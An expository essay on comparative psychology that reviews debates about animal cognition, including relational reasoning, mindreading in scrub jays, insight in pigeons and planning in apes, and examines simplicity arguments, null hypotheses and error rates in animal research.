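Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, extended the reinterpretation hypothesis far beyond the understanding of minds. They accept that animals are very good at learning about relations they can perceive, such as one object being larger than another. But they think only humans can reason about relations between relations, using the roles that things play in them. Preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a bird doesn't look like a dog, or a nest like a doghouse. Penn and colleagues argue that this one difference underlies human language, causal reasoning and the understanding of minds. They also argue that researchers have found "evidence of an absence" of this ability in other animals, which is a stronger claim than saying researchers have found no evidence of it.

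Some of the best evidence comes from a matching task in which an animal sees two pictures, either identical or different, and must choose another pair related in the same way. Apes, baboons and pigeons have all passed some version of it. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could pass by judging how much variety each display contains and choosing the closest match. Joël Fagot and his colleagues trained two baboons and two people with displays of 16 icons, then cut the sample display to two icons. This hardly affected the people. The baboons still did well when the two icons matched but fell to chance when they differed. We'd expect this if they were judging variety, because two different icons have so little variety that they are hard to tell from two identical ones.

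The baboons' errors are a good example of mistakes revealing a process, but chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have passed the task with only two items in the sample. Penn and colleagues attribute this to greater sensitivity to the same perceptual cue. They may be right, but the baboons' errors can't establish that apes that didn't make them rely on that cue.

The evidence for true analogies in animals came from a single chimpanzee, Sarah. In 1981 her experimenters reported that she could complete analogies between shapes and judge that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. Later tests with shapes showed that she was counting how many features changed within each pair. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and shading, because both involved two features. Nobody had repeated the test with tools and household objects, and she had handled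 those objects so often that it is hard to know what she had learned about them.

Animals do better at inferring rank. Male cichlid fish watched fights in which A beat B, B beat C, C beat D and D beat E. They never saw B fight D, but when given a choice between the two, they spent more time near D, the weaker rival. Penn and colleagues agree that results of this kind rule out a traditional explanation by association, but they object that the fish worked out only how to deal with a possible opponent of their own. Nobody has shown that a fish could use the same information to predict how two other fish would behave towards each other, as a person could.

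They also cite the trap tube, a transparent tube with food inside and a hole in the middle. The animal has to push the food out with a stick without letting it fall into the hole. One of four capuchin monkeys learned to do this after about 90 trials, and three of seven adult chimpanzees learned it too. When the experimenters turned the tube so that the hole was on top and harmless, the monkey kept avoiding it, and none of the chimpanzees showed any sign of noticing the change. Three-year-old children solve the original problem within a few trials. Rooks learned a two-trap version quickly, but only one of seven passed when the researchers removed the visual cues they could have relied on. The slow learning and the rooks' failures are better evidence than the results with the turned tube, because an animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless hole, and even one that understood gravity might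 not bother to change its habit.

Penn and colleagues dispute Darwin's claim that human minds differ from animal minds only in degree, yet they describe the gap as a difference in the "degree" to which minds approximate a system that handles symbols according to their roles. They also agree that evolution contains no unbridgeable gaps. Part of their disagreement with Darwin is therefore about wording. They also make the empirical claim that no living animal comes close to humans in this respect, and that this same limitation explains why animals fail at many kinds of task.

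Other researchers replied in the same issue of the journal. Suddendorf (2008), in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, attributes the apparent gap to the extinction of all our closest relatives, and thinks it premature to trace all the differences to one trait. If the extinct species were still alive, we might see a series of small steps. That would show that Darwin was right about how the human mind evolved, but it wouldn't justify presuming that a chimpanzee has M, because all those steps would still separate chimpanzees from humans.

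Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals might reason better about relations if they had the experiences that prepare children to do so, though nobody yet knows what those experiences are. Penn and colleagues had already pointed out, in the article Wasserman was responding to, that decades of language training, some of it as intensive as a human upbringing, had not made animals noticeably better at relational tasks. This weakens Wasserman's suggestion but doesn't refute it, because the training may have left out the experience that matters.

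Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted*, accepts the gap between human and animal minds and asks whether external systems of symbols, such as language, produce it. Penn and colleagues had discussed a man with brain damage who could no longer produce or understand sentences and had lost words such as "belief", but still managed the family's finances and passed tests of causal reasoning and of understanding other minds. However, he had used language for most of his life, and it may have shaped his mind before he lost it. If Lupyan is right, the human capacity depends partly on what people learn from one another. We could then expect other people to share it because they also grew up with symbols, but that reason wouldn't apply to a chimpanzee, however closely related to us.

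Later work has not settled the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2020 study by Bastos and Taylor as showing that kea, a species of New Zealand parrot, solve problems by "domain-general statistical inference". This result counts against the idea that animals' inferences are always tied to one kind of task, but it doesn't show that kea reason about roles, which Penn and colleagues deny. Povinelli and Henley (2020) stress that the hypothesis concerns how animals represent the world, so clever tool use alone doesn't refute it.

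In the same year, Povinelli argued that the methods comparative psychologists use to look for higher-order thinking are "doomed to failure". This raises a question about the earlier claim to have evidence of an absence. By the rules of probability, failing a test can count against a capacity only if passing would count for it, though the two need not count equally. If an animal with the capacity would always pass and an animal without it would pass nine times in ten, a failure shows that the animal lacks the capacity, while a pass is only weak evidence that it has it. So Povinelli could take failures more seriously than successes without contradiction, but only for tests that an animal with the capacity would very probably pass.

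### Similar minds in distant relatives

Two species can also have similar minds without having inherited the similarity. In convergent evolution, similar traits evolve separately, as wings did in birds, bats and insects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a possible mental example. Cuttlefish appear to keep track of what they have eaten, where and when, much as western scrub jays do with the food they hide. Both animals have to cope with a varying food supply, but their lineages separated more than 550 million years ago. If they share this kind of memory, it may well have evolved twice.

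A similarity default based on kinship with jays or with us would give us almost no reason to expect this memory in cuttlefish. Over so long a period, the chance of change on each branch could approach a half, and the ratio in the worked example would then approach 1. But having no reason to expect a capacity is different from having a reason to expect its absence, so this is no grounds for presuming that cuttlefish lack the memory because they are molluscs. Sober says that we would have to judge the minds of creatures from another planet by their behaviour, without extrapolating from ourselves, and cuttlefish are nearly in that position.

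Convergence also makes it harder to say what two species share. A bat's wing consists of extended fingers and an insect's wing grows out of its outer skeleton, yet both produce lift. Jays and cuttlefish might likewise solve the same problem by different mental processes. The philosopher Paul Griffiths argues that it is harder to establish that a mental trait is convergent than that it is homologous. Researchers have to show that both species faced the same problem, but an animal's way of life evolves along with its mind, so the foraging problem it faces today may not be the one that shaped its memory. Some philosophers therefore advise psychologists interested in mechanisms to concentrate on homologous traits.

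Distant species can help explain why a capacity evolves at all. According to the social intelligence hypothesis, complex thought evolved because animals had to deal with complicated societies. This is hard to test with chimpanzees and crows, because both are social and skilled at finding food. Many cuttlefish, squid and octopuses live short, solitary lives. If some of them turned out to reason about causes, social life could not be the only thing that produces such reasoning.

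Good evidence of convergence would also change the calculation for chimpanzees. If what-where-when memory has evolved several times, it must be easier to gain than we might have thought, so we should raise the starting odds for any animal whose way of life would make it useful. But the easier a capacity is to gain, the less we can infer about our ancestors from its presence in humans. In the invented example where the ancestor had only a 1% chance of having M, raising the chance of gaining M from 0.001 to 0.1 cut the probability that chimpanzees have M, given that humans do, from 81% to 17%.

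## Whether explanations by association are simpler

Which of two explanations is simpler depends on what we count. We can count evolutionary changes, but psychologists who call association simple usually mean something else.

Western scrub jays steal from each other's hidden stores of food. In one experiment, Emery and Clayton let jays hide worms in ice cube trays, either in view of a bird in the next cage or in private. Several hours later the jays got the trays back, always in private. They moved a larger share of the worms to new places if another bird had watched them hide the food. They may have understood that the onlooker knew where the worms were, or they may have learned rules from experience, such as to move food they had hidden when another bird was nearby.

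### What "simpler" can mean

| What we count | Simpler explanation | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of mental process | Learned rules | Jays learn by association in any case, so mindreading would be an extra process. |
| Sophistication of the processes | Learned rules | The jay needn't represent what another bird knows. |
| Evolutionary changes | Learned rules | Jays and humans are distant relatives, so mindreading would probably have had to evolve twice. |
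| Assumptions about the animal's past | Mindreading | Each rule needs its own history of rewards or losses. |
| Adjustable quantities in a model | Probably mindreading | Each rule needs its own strength, though nobody can count until both explanations exist as models. |

Some of these rankings are doubtful. In another study, the jays seemed to move more of the worms they had buried close to the onlooker. To learn a rule for this, a jay would have to remember how far each hiding place was from the other bird and relate the distances to later thefts. As van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk point out in *Corvid Re-Caching without 'Theory of Mind'* (2012), that seems cognitively complex, and distance can hardly matter much in a small aviary. So the learned rules may need complex processes too. The mindreading explanation also depends on the jay's past. Only jays that have stolen food seem to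 re-cache, and *After 150 years of watching* notes that both explanations rely on the same general experience of hiding food and being robbed.

Michael Tomasello and Josep Call objected that sceptics about mindreading in chimpanzees explain almost every result with a new rule, while a single hypothesis of mindreading explains them all. But mindreading may be a more complicated process than any of the rules, so we have to choose between one complicated process and many simple ones.

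Which explanation is simpler can also depend on the range of species we want to explain. Beckers, De Houwer and Dwyer (2016), in *Reasoning Versus Association in Animal Cognition*, start from the widely accepted view that association can't explain all human learning. We could then suppose that other mammals learn only by association, which gives each of them a simpler mind but requires a separate theory for humans. Or we could apply the human theory to all mammals, which requires only one theory but attributes more complicated minds to the other mammals.

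Combining several measures of simplicity in one definition doesn't settle which explanation is simpler, because the measures can conflict. Epstein (1984), in *The Principle of Parsimony and Some Applications in Psychology*, prefers the theory that is briefer, makes assumptions we can easily drop, refers to observable things and is as general as possible. The mindreading explanation of the jays' behavior is briefer and more general, but the explanation by rules refers to things we can observe. Dacey complains in *The Varieties of Parsimony in Psychology* that psychologists have no systematic way to settle such conflicts.

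### When simplicity is evidence

Sober argues that simplicity alone is not a reason to favour a hypothesis. In his OECS entry on Ockham's razor, he says that when we do have reason to favour the simpler hypothesis, that reason usually depends on facts about the subject matter.

One of his examples comes from child development. At about 18 months, children start sorting objects into categories without prompting, and start asking for the names of things. Around the same time, they begin to solve problems about hidden objects and to use the word "gone". Sorting develops together with naming, and finding hidden objects develops together with "gone", but the two pairs don't develop together. This makes a single general cause, such as an improvement in memory or attention, unlikely, even though it would be the simplest explanation of all four changes.

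Dubova (2025) makes a similar point about drugs. It may be reasonable to start by assuming that an untested drug does nothing, but it's less reasonable to assume that aspirin has no side effects, because we already know it acts on the body. Anyone who says that an animal lacks some capacity "until proven otherwise" likewise needs to say whether the animal is more like the untested drug or like aspirin.

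Probability theory offers a more general argument for assuming fewer processes, but the argument doesn't show that jays lack mindreading. The claim that jays learn by association can't be less probable than the claim that they learn by association and also read minds, because the second claim includes the first. But the first claim leaves open whether they read minds. Someone who uses the difference default to conclude that they don't is claiming that jays learn by association and lack mindreading, and that claim can be less probable than the second.

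Suppose, with invented numbers, there is a 60% chance that jays are capable of both association and mindreading, a 35% chance that they are capable only of association, and a 5% chance of something else. Then there is a 95% chance that they learn by association, but only a 35% chance that they do so without mindreading. Voudouris reports in *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization* that Tobias Starzak makes the same point about evolution. Sober distinguishes the "razor of silence", under which we don't mention an unneeded process, from the "razor of denial", under which we deny that it exists. The argument from probability supports only the razor of silence.

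Simplicity has a firmer justification in statistics. A model with many adjustable quantities can fit accidents in the data, which won't recur in new data. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed a correction, which we can write as:

score = log-likelihood − number of adjustable quantities

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the data when its adjustable quantities are set to the values that fit best. Suppose a set of learned rules has six adjustable quantities and a log-likelihood of −40, while a mindreading model has two and a log-likelihood of −42. Subtracting the number of adjustable quantities from each log-likelihood gives scores of −46 for the learned rules and −44 for the mindreading model. The mindreading model fits the existing data slightly worse, but its higher score means we should expect it to predict new data better.

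Akaike proved that, under certain assumptions, his method gives an unbiased estimate of a model's predictive accuracy. His proof connects simplicity with accurate prediction, though a model can predict well without being true. Simplicity here means having fewer adjustable quantities, so a model gains no advantage just because the processes in it are associative.

### The line between association and cognition

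All of this assumes we can tell an associative explanation from a cognitive one. In *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and 'Mere Association'*, Buckner (2011) uses the term Standard Practice for accepting a cognitive explanation of an animal's behaviour only after carefully ruling out associative ones. He thinks the practice is sound but the distinction behind it is in crisis.

The crisis arises because associative models have become so powerful. Psychologists once thought of association as a link that grows stronger whenever two things occur together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind* explains that in the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, the strength of a link depends on whether a prediction comes true. This accounts for blocking, in which an animal learns little about a second signal when the first already predicts the outcome.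 Later models added attention, background knowledge and interactions between links. Some combination of these tools now seems able to explain almost any behaviour.

Buckner considers a worrying argument that cognition probably doesn't exist. It assumes that cognition and association exclude each other, that associative models will eventually explain all behaviour, and that cognition exists only where it explains behaviour. He replies that the argument uses "associative" in two senses. Standard Practice uses the word for one of two kinds of process in the animal, but in "associative models" it describes how scientists represent a process. Just as a black-and-white photograph can depict someone who isn't black and white, a network of links might represent a process that deserves to be called reasoning.

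This reply defends cognitive explanations but makes Standard Practice harder to follow, because a successful associative model no longer shows that the process is merely associative. Researchers have to decide which abilities would distinguish cognitive processes from merely associative ones. Buckner borrows a definition from Sober, on which one mechanism is higher than another if it can produce everything the other can and more. If an animal fails a suitable test for the additional abilities, that counts against the higher mechanism. Researchers can therefore justify controls for association without claiming that association is simple.

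In *Rethinking associations in psychology*, Dacey (2016) treats association as a "highly abstract filler term" for a causal relation between mental representations. Suppose that seeing dark clouds makes someone think of her umbrella. Calling this an association means that one thought brings on the other, but leaves open how. A habit might connect them, or she might reason that it will rain. On this view, a psychologist who calls a jay's behaviour associative hasn't yet said what process produces it, so she can't claim that the process is simple. Her description is safer because it commits her to less, but a more detailed cognitive account could also be true.

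Voudouris (2025), in *Analogies And The Associative-Cognitive Distinction In Comparative Psychology*, traces the distinction between associative and cognitive explanations to how researchers come up with hypotheses. They often work by analogy, either with human psychology or with the theory of associative learning, and then label the hypothesis according to its source. For example, the hypothesis that jays read minds comes from the study of people, while the hypothesis that they follow learned rules comes from the study of conditioning. Voudouris thinks the resulting hypotheses are related in complex ways and don't fall into two natural kinds. If he is right, it makes little sense to ask whether associative explanations as a class are simpler, though we can still compare two particular explanations.

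### Pigeons and the out-of-reach banana

In 1917 Wolfgang Köhler reported that a chimpanzee that could not reach a hanging banana paced for several minutes, then suddenly pushed a box towards it, climbed up and tore the banana down. Köhler attributed such solutions to insight. In *'Insight' in the pigeon*, Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984) tried to reproduce the performance in pigeons by training them in its parts.

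The researchers rewarded the birds for pushing a box towards a green spot placed at random positions along the wall. Separately, they trained the birds to climb onto a fixed box and peck a small model banana. They also left the birds alone with the banana until the birds stopped flying and jumping at it. They never rewarded a bird for pushing the box when the banana was there.

The experimenters then hung the banana out of reach and put the box elsewhere. The first three birds looked back and forth between the box and the banana, stretched towards the banana and then rather suddenly began to push. They steered the box towards the banana, stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked. Birds with incomplete training did much worse. Two that had learned to climb but not to push never moved the box. Two that had learned to push without a target pushed it about aimlessly, although one stopped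 under the banana after more than 14 minutes. Epstein (1987), in *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, reported that another pigeon opened a door to get the box.

So a sudden and apparently purposeful solution doesn't require sudden understanding. But the training supplied most of the solution, and Epstein and colleagues admitted that they couldn't yet explain why the birds pushed towards the banana, since the birds had learned to push only towards the spot. They suggested that rewards for pecking the banana had made it important to the birds, and reported that birds trained only to push towards the spot ignored the banana until they had also learned to peck it. The crucial step, treating the banana as a goal for pushing, still lacks a detailed associative explanation.

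Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, found that the details of training matter a great deal. Their first pigeon pushed the box around for 20 minutes without solving the problem. They had left out sessions in which the target was absent and pushing went unrewarded. After they added these sessions and a short delay before each reward, the bird solved the problem in 128 seconds.

They also pointed out that Epstein's results hadn't ruled out understanding, so they offered pigeons a choice of two boxes. One had a flat top, and the other had a funnel and blunt spikes that made it almost impossible to stand on. The birds had received equal rewards for pushing each box. One pigeon pushed both around and never reached the banana. Another reached it in all three tests, but in one of them moved the useless box 302 centimetres and the useful one 183. With just the useful box available,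 it took 24 seconds to reach the banana.

This counts against the idea that the pigeons knew what the box was for, though Cook and Fowler described only two birds in detail. The pigeons had practised standing only on other boxes, so they had to judge these two by sight. A bird might understand that a box can raise it up but not notice that spikes will prevent it from standing. The results also don't show how Köhler's chimpanzee solved its problem. Epstein and colleagues thought that chimpanzees have probably had similar experiences before they succeed, but a chimpanzee might use those experiences differently from a pigeon.

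### A jay that forgets where its worms are

Van der Vaart and colleagues wanted to explain re-caching without mindreading and without a separate learned rule for every result. They built a computer model of a jay with a memory system adapted from models of human memory. The model jay remembered a hiding place better the more often and the more recently it had used it. They added one learned rule, to hide food far from other birds, and assumed that stress makes a jay hide and move more food. Failed searches for food and onlookers both caused stress, and dominant onlookers caused more than subordinate ones.

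When another bird watched, stress made the simulated jay move worms while it was still hiding them. It later remembered many places it had already emptied. Searching them and finding nothing caused more stress, so it moved more worms, even though it had no memory of being watched. The model also reproduced the effect of distance. The simulated jay put fewer worms in the tray near the onlooker, so it failed more often when it later searched that tray, and then moved a larger share of the worms it did find there.

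The result is ingenious, because nobody programmed the simulated jay to protect its food. But van der Vaart and colleagues did program it to move more food when watched and to respond more strongly to dominant birds, so the model explains only how these effects could persist for hours after the onlooker has gone. They also set three adjustable quantities to match the behaviour of real jays, although the results depended only mildly on the exact values.

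The model needs further additions to explain other findings. Real jays seem to remember which bird watched them hide which food. Van der Vaart and colleagues suggest that seeing an onlooker again might revive the stress the jay felt at the time. To explain why only jays that have stolen food re-cache, they suggest that other jays don't find a bird in the next cage threatening. Each suggestion is plausible, but together they begin to reintroduce the separate, special explanations that the model was meant to avoid.

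One testable prediction of the model was that any source of stress, including the discovery that food is missing, should increase re-caching. Researchers then tested whether real thefts make scrub jays hide more food, and stated their conclusion in the title of their report, *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*. This is evidence against the stress model, but not against other explanations that don't involve mindreading.

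### Planning without a plan

Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught orangutans and bonobos to use a tool to get a reward from an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose between the tool and three useless objects. The ape had to leave the room with its choice. When it came back 1 or 14 hours later, it could use the tool if it had taken it. The apes' success seemed to show that they were planning. In a similar study, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath tested ravens.

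In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Lind simulated both studies with a model that stores the value of each action in a given situation and the value of the situation itself. After each step, both values move towards the value of whatever came next:

new value = old value + learning rate × (value of what came next − old value)

Suppose food is worth 10 and the learning rate is one half. The first time an ape uses the tool and gets food, the value of using it rises from 0 to 5, and so does the value of being at the apparatus. The next time the ape picks up the tool and arrives at the apparatus, the value of picking up the tool rises from 0 to 2.5, although that action has never produced food directly. This is called conditioned reinforcement, and animal trainers rely on it when they teach an animal to work for a click that has regularly come before food.

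The simulated animals chose the useful objects and reproduced the main patterns in both studies. Lind concluded that nobody can rule out association as a complete explanation of those patterns. He also argued that researchers who control for association often consider only its simplest forms, and so may reject it wrongly. *Great apes can defer exchange* describes an experiment in which apes kept an object to trade later, and similarly concedes that they may have chosen the object because it had brought them many rewards in the past.

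Lind assumed that the animals already knew how to hold objects, move between rooms and interact with the experimenters. His sequence for the apes also leaves out the hours between taking the tool and reaching the apparatus. This omission matters less if the apes learned to value the tool during training, when they didn't have to wait, as they could have. But if they went on learning during the tests, they would have had to connect a choice with a reward many hours later.

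He also fitted his model to results that were already known, a weakness that cognitive theories can share, as Beckers and colleagues note. A stronger test would separate the accounts by letting apes see the experimenters remove the apparatus for good before offering them the tool. Apes that choose the tool only because they value it should still take it, while apes that are planning to use it should lose interest.

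Lind's model closely resembles the reinforcement learning used in artificial intelligence. Such models make associative explanations precise enough to test, but they make it harder to assume that "associative" means "simple". In *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (2023), Brea, Clayton and Gerstner used this approach to build two models of food-hiding birds. In one, the simulated bird's preference for a hiding place changes after each success or failure there, while in the other, the bird consults a list of remembered visits. Both models could account for 28 published experiments.

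### Simplicity as a way to find hypotheses

Voudouris thinks simplicity is useful for inventing hypotheses but shouldn't help us choose between them. In 2020 Fayet, Hansen and Biro reported two puffins, one in Wales and one in Iceland, that appeared to scratch themselves with sticks, and suggested that the birds were using tools. Benjamin Farrar proposed that a puffin playing with a stick had scratched itself by accident, and others suggested the sticks were for nests or for display. These critics regarded their explanations as simpler. But defenders of the tool-use explanation could reply that puffins already need fine motor control and some understanding of materials to build nests, so using a stick might require no new ability.

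The appeal to simplicity didn't settle what the puffins were doing, but it gave researchers several explanations to test. Voudouris argues that simplicity helps because a search for simpler hypotheses has a natural limit, such as an inborn response that needs no learning, while a search for more complicated ones has no obvious limit. He adds that similarity to humans can guide a search in the same way, because its limit is a process identical to ours. About half of the 220 comparative psychologists he and his colleagues surveyed said that Morgan's Canon or the distinction between association and cognition helped them design controls.

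Zentall (2018), in *Morgan's Canon*, defends the Canon as a challenge to develop experiments that can separate conditioning from more complex processes. But having a reason to test an explanation doesn't make it more likely to be true, so simplicity doesn't favour assuming either similarity or difference in general. It can favour one explanation in a particular case if we can say which facts make the simpler explanation more likely. For example, jays are distant relatives of humans, which is a reason to give mindreading in jays lower starting odds, but this reason doesn't apply to chimpanzees, which are close relatives.

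## What the null hypothesis and error rates can justify

Another argument for assuming difference by default is based on ordinary statistical practice. In a standard test, the null hypothesis is usually that there is no effect, and researchers keep it until the data give them grounds to reject it. They also take more care to avoid false positives than false negatives. If the null hypothesis is that an animal lacks some ability, assuming difference may seem like ordinary good scientific practice.

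### How the test works

Suppose eight monkeys each get one try at a task with two options, so a monkey that guesses has a 50% chance of passing. The null hypothesis is that they all guess. The researcher calculates the p-value, which is the probability of at least as many passes as she observed if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, she rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below 5%. Guessing monkeys would produce seven or more passes 3.5% of the time, and six or more about 14% of the time, so she needs at least seven passes to reject it.

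The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect that really exists. Suppose that monkeys with the ability pass 75% of the time, because they sometimes get distracted. The probability of seven or eight passes is then:

8 × 0.75⁷ × 0.25 + 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.37

So the test would miss the ability about 63% of the time. If the monkeys lack the ability, the test fails about 96% of the time. A failure is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely if they lack the ability as if they have it, and should lower the probability that they have it from 50% to about 40%. A success is about ten times as likely if they have the ability, and should raise the probability from 50% to about 91%.

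Some failed tests are even evidence for the ability. Monkeys that pass 75% of the time will average six passes out of eight, and that result is nearly three times as likely if they have the ability as if they are guessing. But six passes aren't enough for statistical significance, so a researcher who reports only that the monkeys failed the test hides evidence that they have the ability.

A larger study would make a failed test more informative. With 23 monkeys and at least 16 passes required, the risk of a false positive would stay below 5% and the power would rise to 80%. A failed test would be nearly five times as likely if the ability is absent as if it is present.

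Textbooks often recommend accepting a 20% risk of a false negative (80% power) but only a 5% risk of a false positive. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed this kind of test, thought that which error is worse depends on the consequences. In a 1933 paper that Bausman and Halina quote, they compared balancing the two errors to deciding how many judges must vote to convict a prisoner, which requires weighing the risk of convicting an innocent person against the risk of acquitting a guilty one. They thought mathematics could show only how to control the two risks.

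A null hypothesis of "no effect" also doesn't always mean "no ability". If a researcher gives the same task to chimpanzees and children, the usual null hypothesis is that both groups do equally well. Anyone who thinks we must believe the null hypothesis until we have data to reject it would have to assume that chimpanzees do as well as children on the task.

### Missing a truth and asserting a falsehood

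In their 2014 article, Andrews and Huss accept that research on animal minds is sometimes biased against human-like abilities. They trace the bias to how researchers word the null hypothesis, or to a preference for one kind of error, and argue that neither follows from proper use of Neyman and Pearson's method. In *Assumptions in animal cognition research*, they present part of the argument as a dilemma about what a false negative is.

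Suppose the null hypothesis is that monkeys lack some ability, and it is false. A researcher who fails to reject it commits a false negative. She has missed a discovery but hasn't claimed anything untrue, so it is reasonable to think this less serious than a false positive. But she also hasn't concluded that the monkeys lack the ability. If she instead accepts the null hypothesis and announces that they lack it, her claim is as false as a false positive would be, and she can no longer call it the lesser error. The difference default requires her to draw this conclusion, yet it excuses the risk of error on the grounds that a false negative is only a missed discovery.

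Andrews and Huss also see no good reason to make the absence of the ability the null hypothesis. One textbook advises students to choose a dull or disappointing outcome as the null, but people differ on which outcome that is. Some would be amazed if animals could read minds, while others would be equally amazed if our closest relatives shared none of our psychological abilities.

They don't mention a practical reason to start by assuming the monkeys are guessing, which is that guessing gives an exact pass rate. If the monkeys have the ability, they might pass 60% or 90% of the time, so the researcher can't calculate a p-value from that hypothesis without also assuming a pass rate. This is a reason to base the calculation on guessing, but it doesn't make it more likely that the monkeys are guessing.

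A sceptic could avoid the dilemma by staying agnostic. Andrews and Huss reply that sceptics often don't, and quote Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli's statement that nonhuman animals "didn't (and still don't) get it". That is a denial, but Penn and his colleagues thought they had evidence of absence, such as the baboons' errors in matching tasks, so they weren't relying only on a failure to reject the null hypothesis.

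It is also unclear which abilities a sceptical null hypothesis should cover. Some sceptics apply it to abilities we know from everyday psychology, such as understanding what someone else wants. But Andrews and Huss point out that the same sceptics freely attribute memories, goals, fear and even beliefs to animals. These concepts also come from everyday psychology, so that can't be the reason to treat an ability sceptically.

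### Null hypotheses in name only

Bausman and Halina explain why researchers give an ordinary null hypothesis the benefit of the doubt. In a memory experiment, people's scores vary with age, education and other factors. Researchers assign people to groups at random and use the variation within each group to estimate how large a difference between groups could arise by chance. If they keep the null hypothesis, they admit that this known variation might explain the result.

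Physicists reasoned the same way about the Higgs boson. They already knew that other processes could produce similar patterns of particle decay, and they announced the discovery when the chance of those processes alone producing the observed pattern was about 1 in 3.5 million. If the chance had been high, they would have reported a lack of evidence for the boson, not a discovery of the background processes.

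Bausman and Halina use the term "pseudo-null" for a hypothesis that researchers call null although it lacks this role. Their main example is the behaviour-reading hypothesis. Derek Penn and Povinelli said researchers must reject it before they can have evidence of mindreading. Chimpanzees, for example, prefer to steal food that a rival can't see. According to the hypothesis, they follow a rule, such as avoiding food when nothing blocks the line between it and the rival's eyes, without thinking about what the rival sees.

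This may be true, but it is a rival theory of why the chimpanzees chose as they did, not a hypothesis of no effect. It becomes relevant only after a statistical test has made luck an unlikely explanation. Defenders might reply that everyone agrees apes can learn from such cues. Bausman and Halina answer that apes may be able to learn rules of this kind without having the particular ones that would explain a given experiment.

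They describe a similar dispute in ecology. Stephen Hubbell's neutral theory uses random births and deaths, immigration and the formation of new species to explain how common different species are. In the theory, no species has an advantage over another. Hubbell called it a null hypothesis and argued that when it fits the data, the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants a more complex theory. But Drew Purves and Stephen Pacala showed that a community under strong selection could produce the same pattern. They imagined two groups of species, each unable to live in the other's habitat, and chance governed what happened within each group. The neutral theory would fit the combined community even though selection kept the two groups apart, so a good fit didn't show that selection was absent.

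Calling a hypothesis "null" might simply mean that it already has better evidence. Bausman and Halina accept that this could be a reason to favour it, but they want researchers to present that evidence and stop using a statistical term to give the hypothesis authority.

Sceptics about mindreading may also misjudge what a significant result supports. Halina argues in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology* that an experiment is good evidence for a hypothesis only if it could have shown the hypothesis to be false. Suppose a scale that can't detect changes of less than a kilo reads 50 kilos both before and after someone runs a marathon. The readings are good evidence that the runner didn't lose five kilos, but no evidence that she didn't lose 600 grams. Halina thinks the mindreading hypothesis passed real tests, because the chimpanzees could have failed to behave as it predicted. Sceptics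 explained the chimpanzees' successes by behaviour-reading, but they would have counted failures in its favour too, so the experiments couldn't have shown behaviour-reading to be false.

In a commentary on Halina's paper, the philosopher Robert Lurz objects that the experiments didn't test mindreading severely either. Chimpanzees that follow a rule about lines of gaze, without understanding seeing, would still take the hidden food. Lurz is right that when two explanations predict the same result, a low p-value doesn't show which is correct. The 5% threshold limits how often researchers mistake chance for an effect, but not how often they misidentify the cause of a real effect. Halina's argument works better against rules that critics invent after seeing the results, because they can adjust such rules to fit almost anything.

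### Choosing the null hypothesis by evidence

Irina Mikhalevich, who also commented on Halina's paper, thinks sceptics treat behaviour-reading as the default because they consider it simpler. They therefore don't need the experiments to support it. She says that to answer them, we have to ask what justifies treating a hypothesis as the default.

Mikhalevich (2014), in *Experiment and Animal Minds*, argues that comparative psychologists are biased towards crediting animals with too little. Critics had blamed this bias on psychologists' greater fear of false positives than of false negatives, but she thinks these critics neglected the choice of null hypothesis. She would keep the usual control of error rates and choose as the null the hypothesis with the best empirical and theoretical support, rather than the simplest one.

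Suppose earlier research suggests that the eight monkeys have the ability and should each pass 75% of the time. One way to apply her proposal is to make this the null hypothesis and reject it only if three or fewer monkeys pass. The table compares this test with the original one.

| Monkeys that pass | Probability if they guess | Probability if they have the ability | If guessing is the null | If the ability is the null |
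|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 36.3% | 2.7% | Keep guessing | Reject the ability |
| 4 to 6 | 60.2% | 60.6% | Keep guessing | Keep the ability |
| 7 or 8 | 3.5% | 36.7% | Reject guessing | Keep the ability |

If there are between four and six passes, the researcher will not reject the hypothesis she started with, whichever it was. This happens about 60% of the time whether or not the monkeys have the ability. If she believes the null hypothesis whenever she fails to reject it, she will usually end up believing what she assumed at the start.

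Mikhalevich's proposal improves on choosing by simplicity, since an assumption with so much influence should at least have evidence behind it. But the table gives a reason not to believe a null hypothesis just because a study fails to reject it. Dacey's objection also applies to the proposal, because a default has the same privilege however small its lead over the alternatives. The earlier evidence may be misleading too. If researchers have treated several small failed studies as proof that an ability is absent, absence will look like the best-supported hypothesis and become the null again.

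The same issue arises in the study of extinct humans. Stibbard-Hawkes proposed taking "cognitively modern" as the null hypothesis for every species of *Homo*. In reply, *Advancing paleoanthropology beyond default nulls* (2025) draws on the debate about animals and recommends following the evidence instead of fixing a null hypothesis in advance. Reversing the default would guard against underestimating extinct humans, but it would also let a poor archaeological record count in their favour.

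### How researchers report failed tests

Farrar and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research*, examined how often scientists confuse a non-significant result with no effect. They searched journals and other sources backwards from March 2021 and analysed 283 articles with negative claims in their titles or abstracts. Of the 44 titles that made such a claim, 37 (84%) presented the result as no effect, as did 174 of 278 reports of results in abstracts (63%) and 113 of 276 in results sections (41%).

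The wording was often bolder in the abstract than in the results section. In 119 cases, the results section correctly reported a non-significant difference and the abstract reported either a non-significant difference or no effect. The abstract reported no effect in 67 of these cases. Farrar and colleagues suggest word limits and the attraction of bolder claims as possible reasons.

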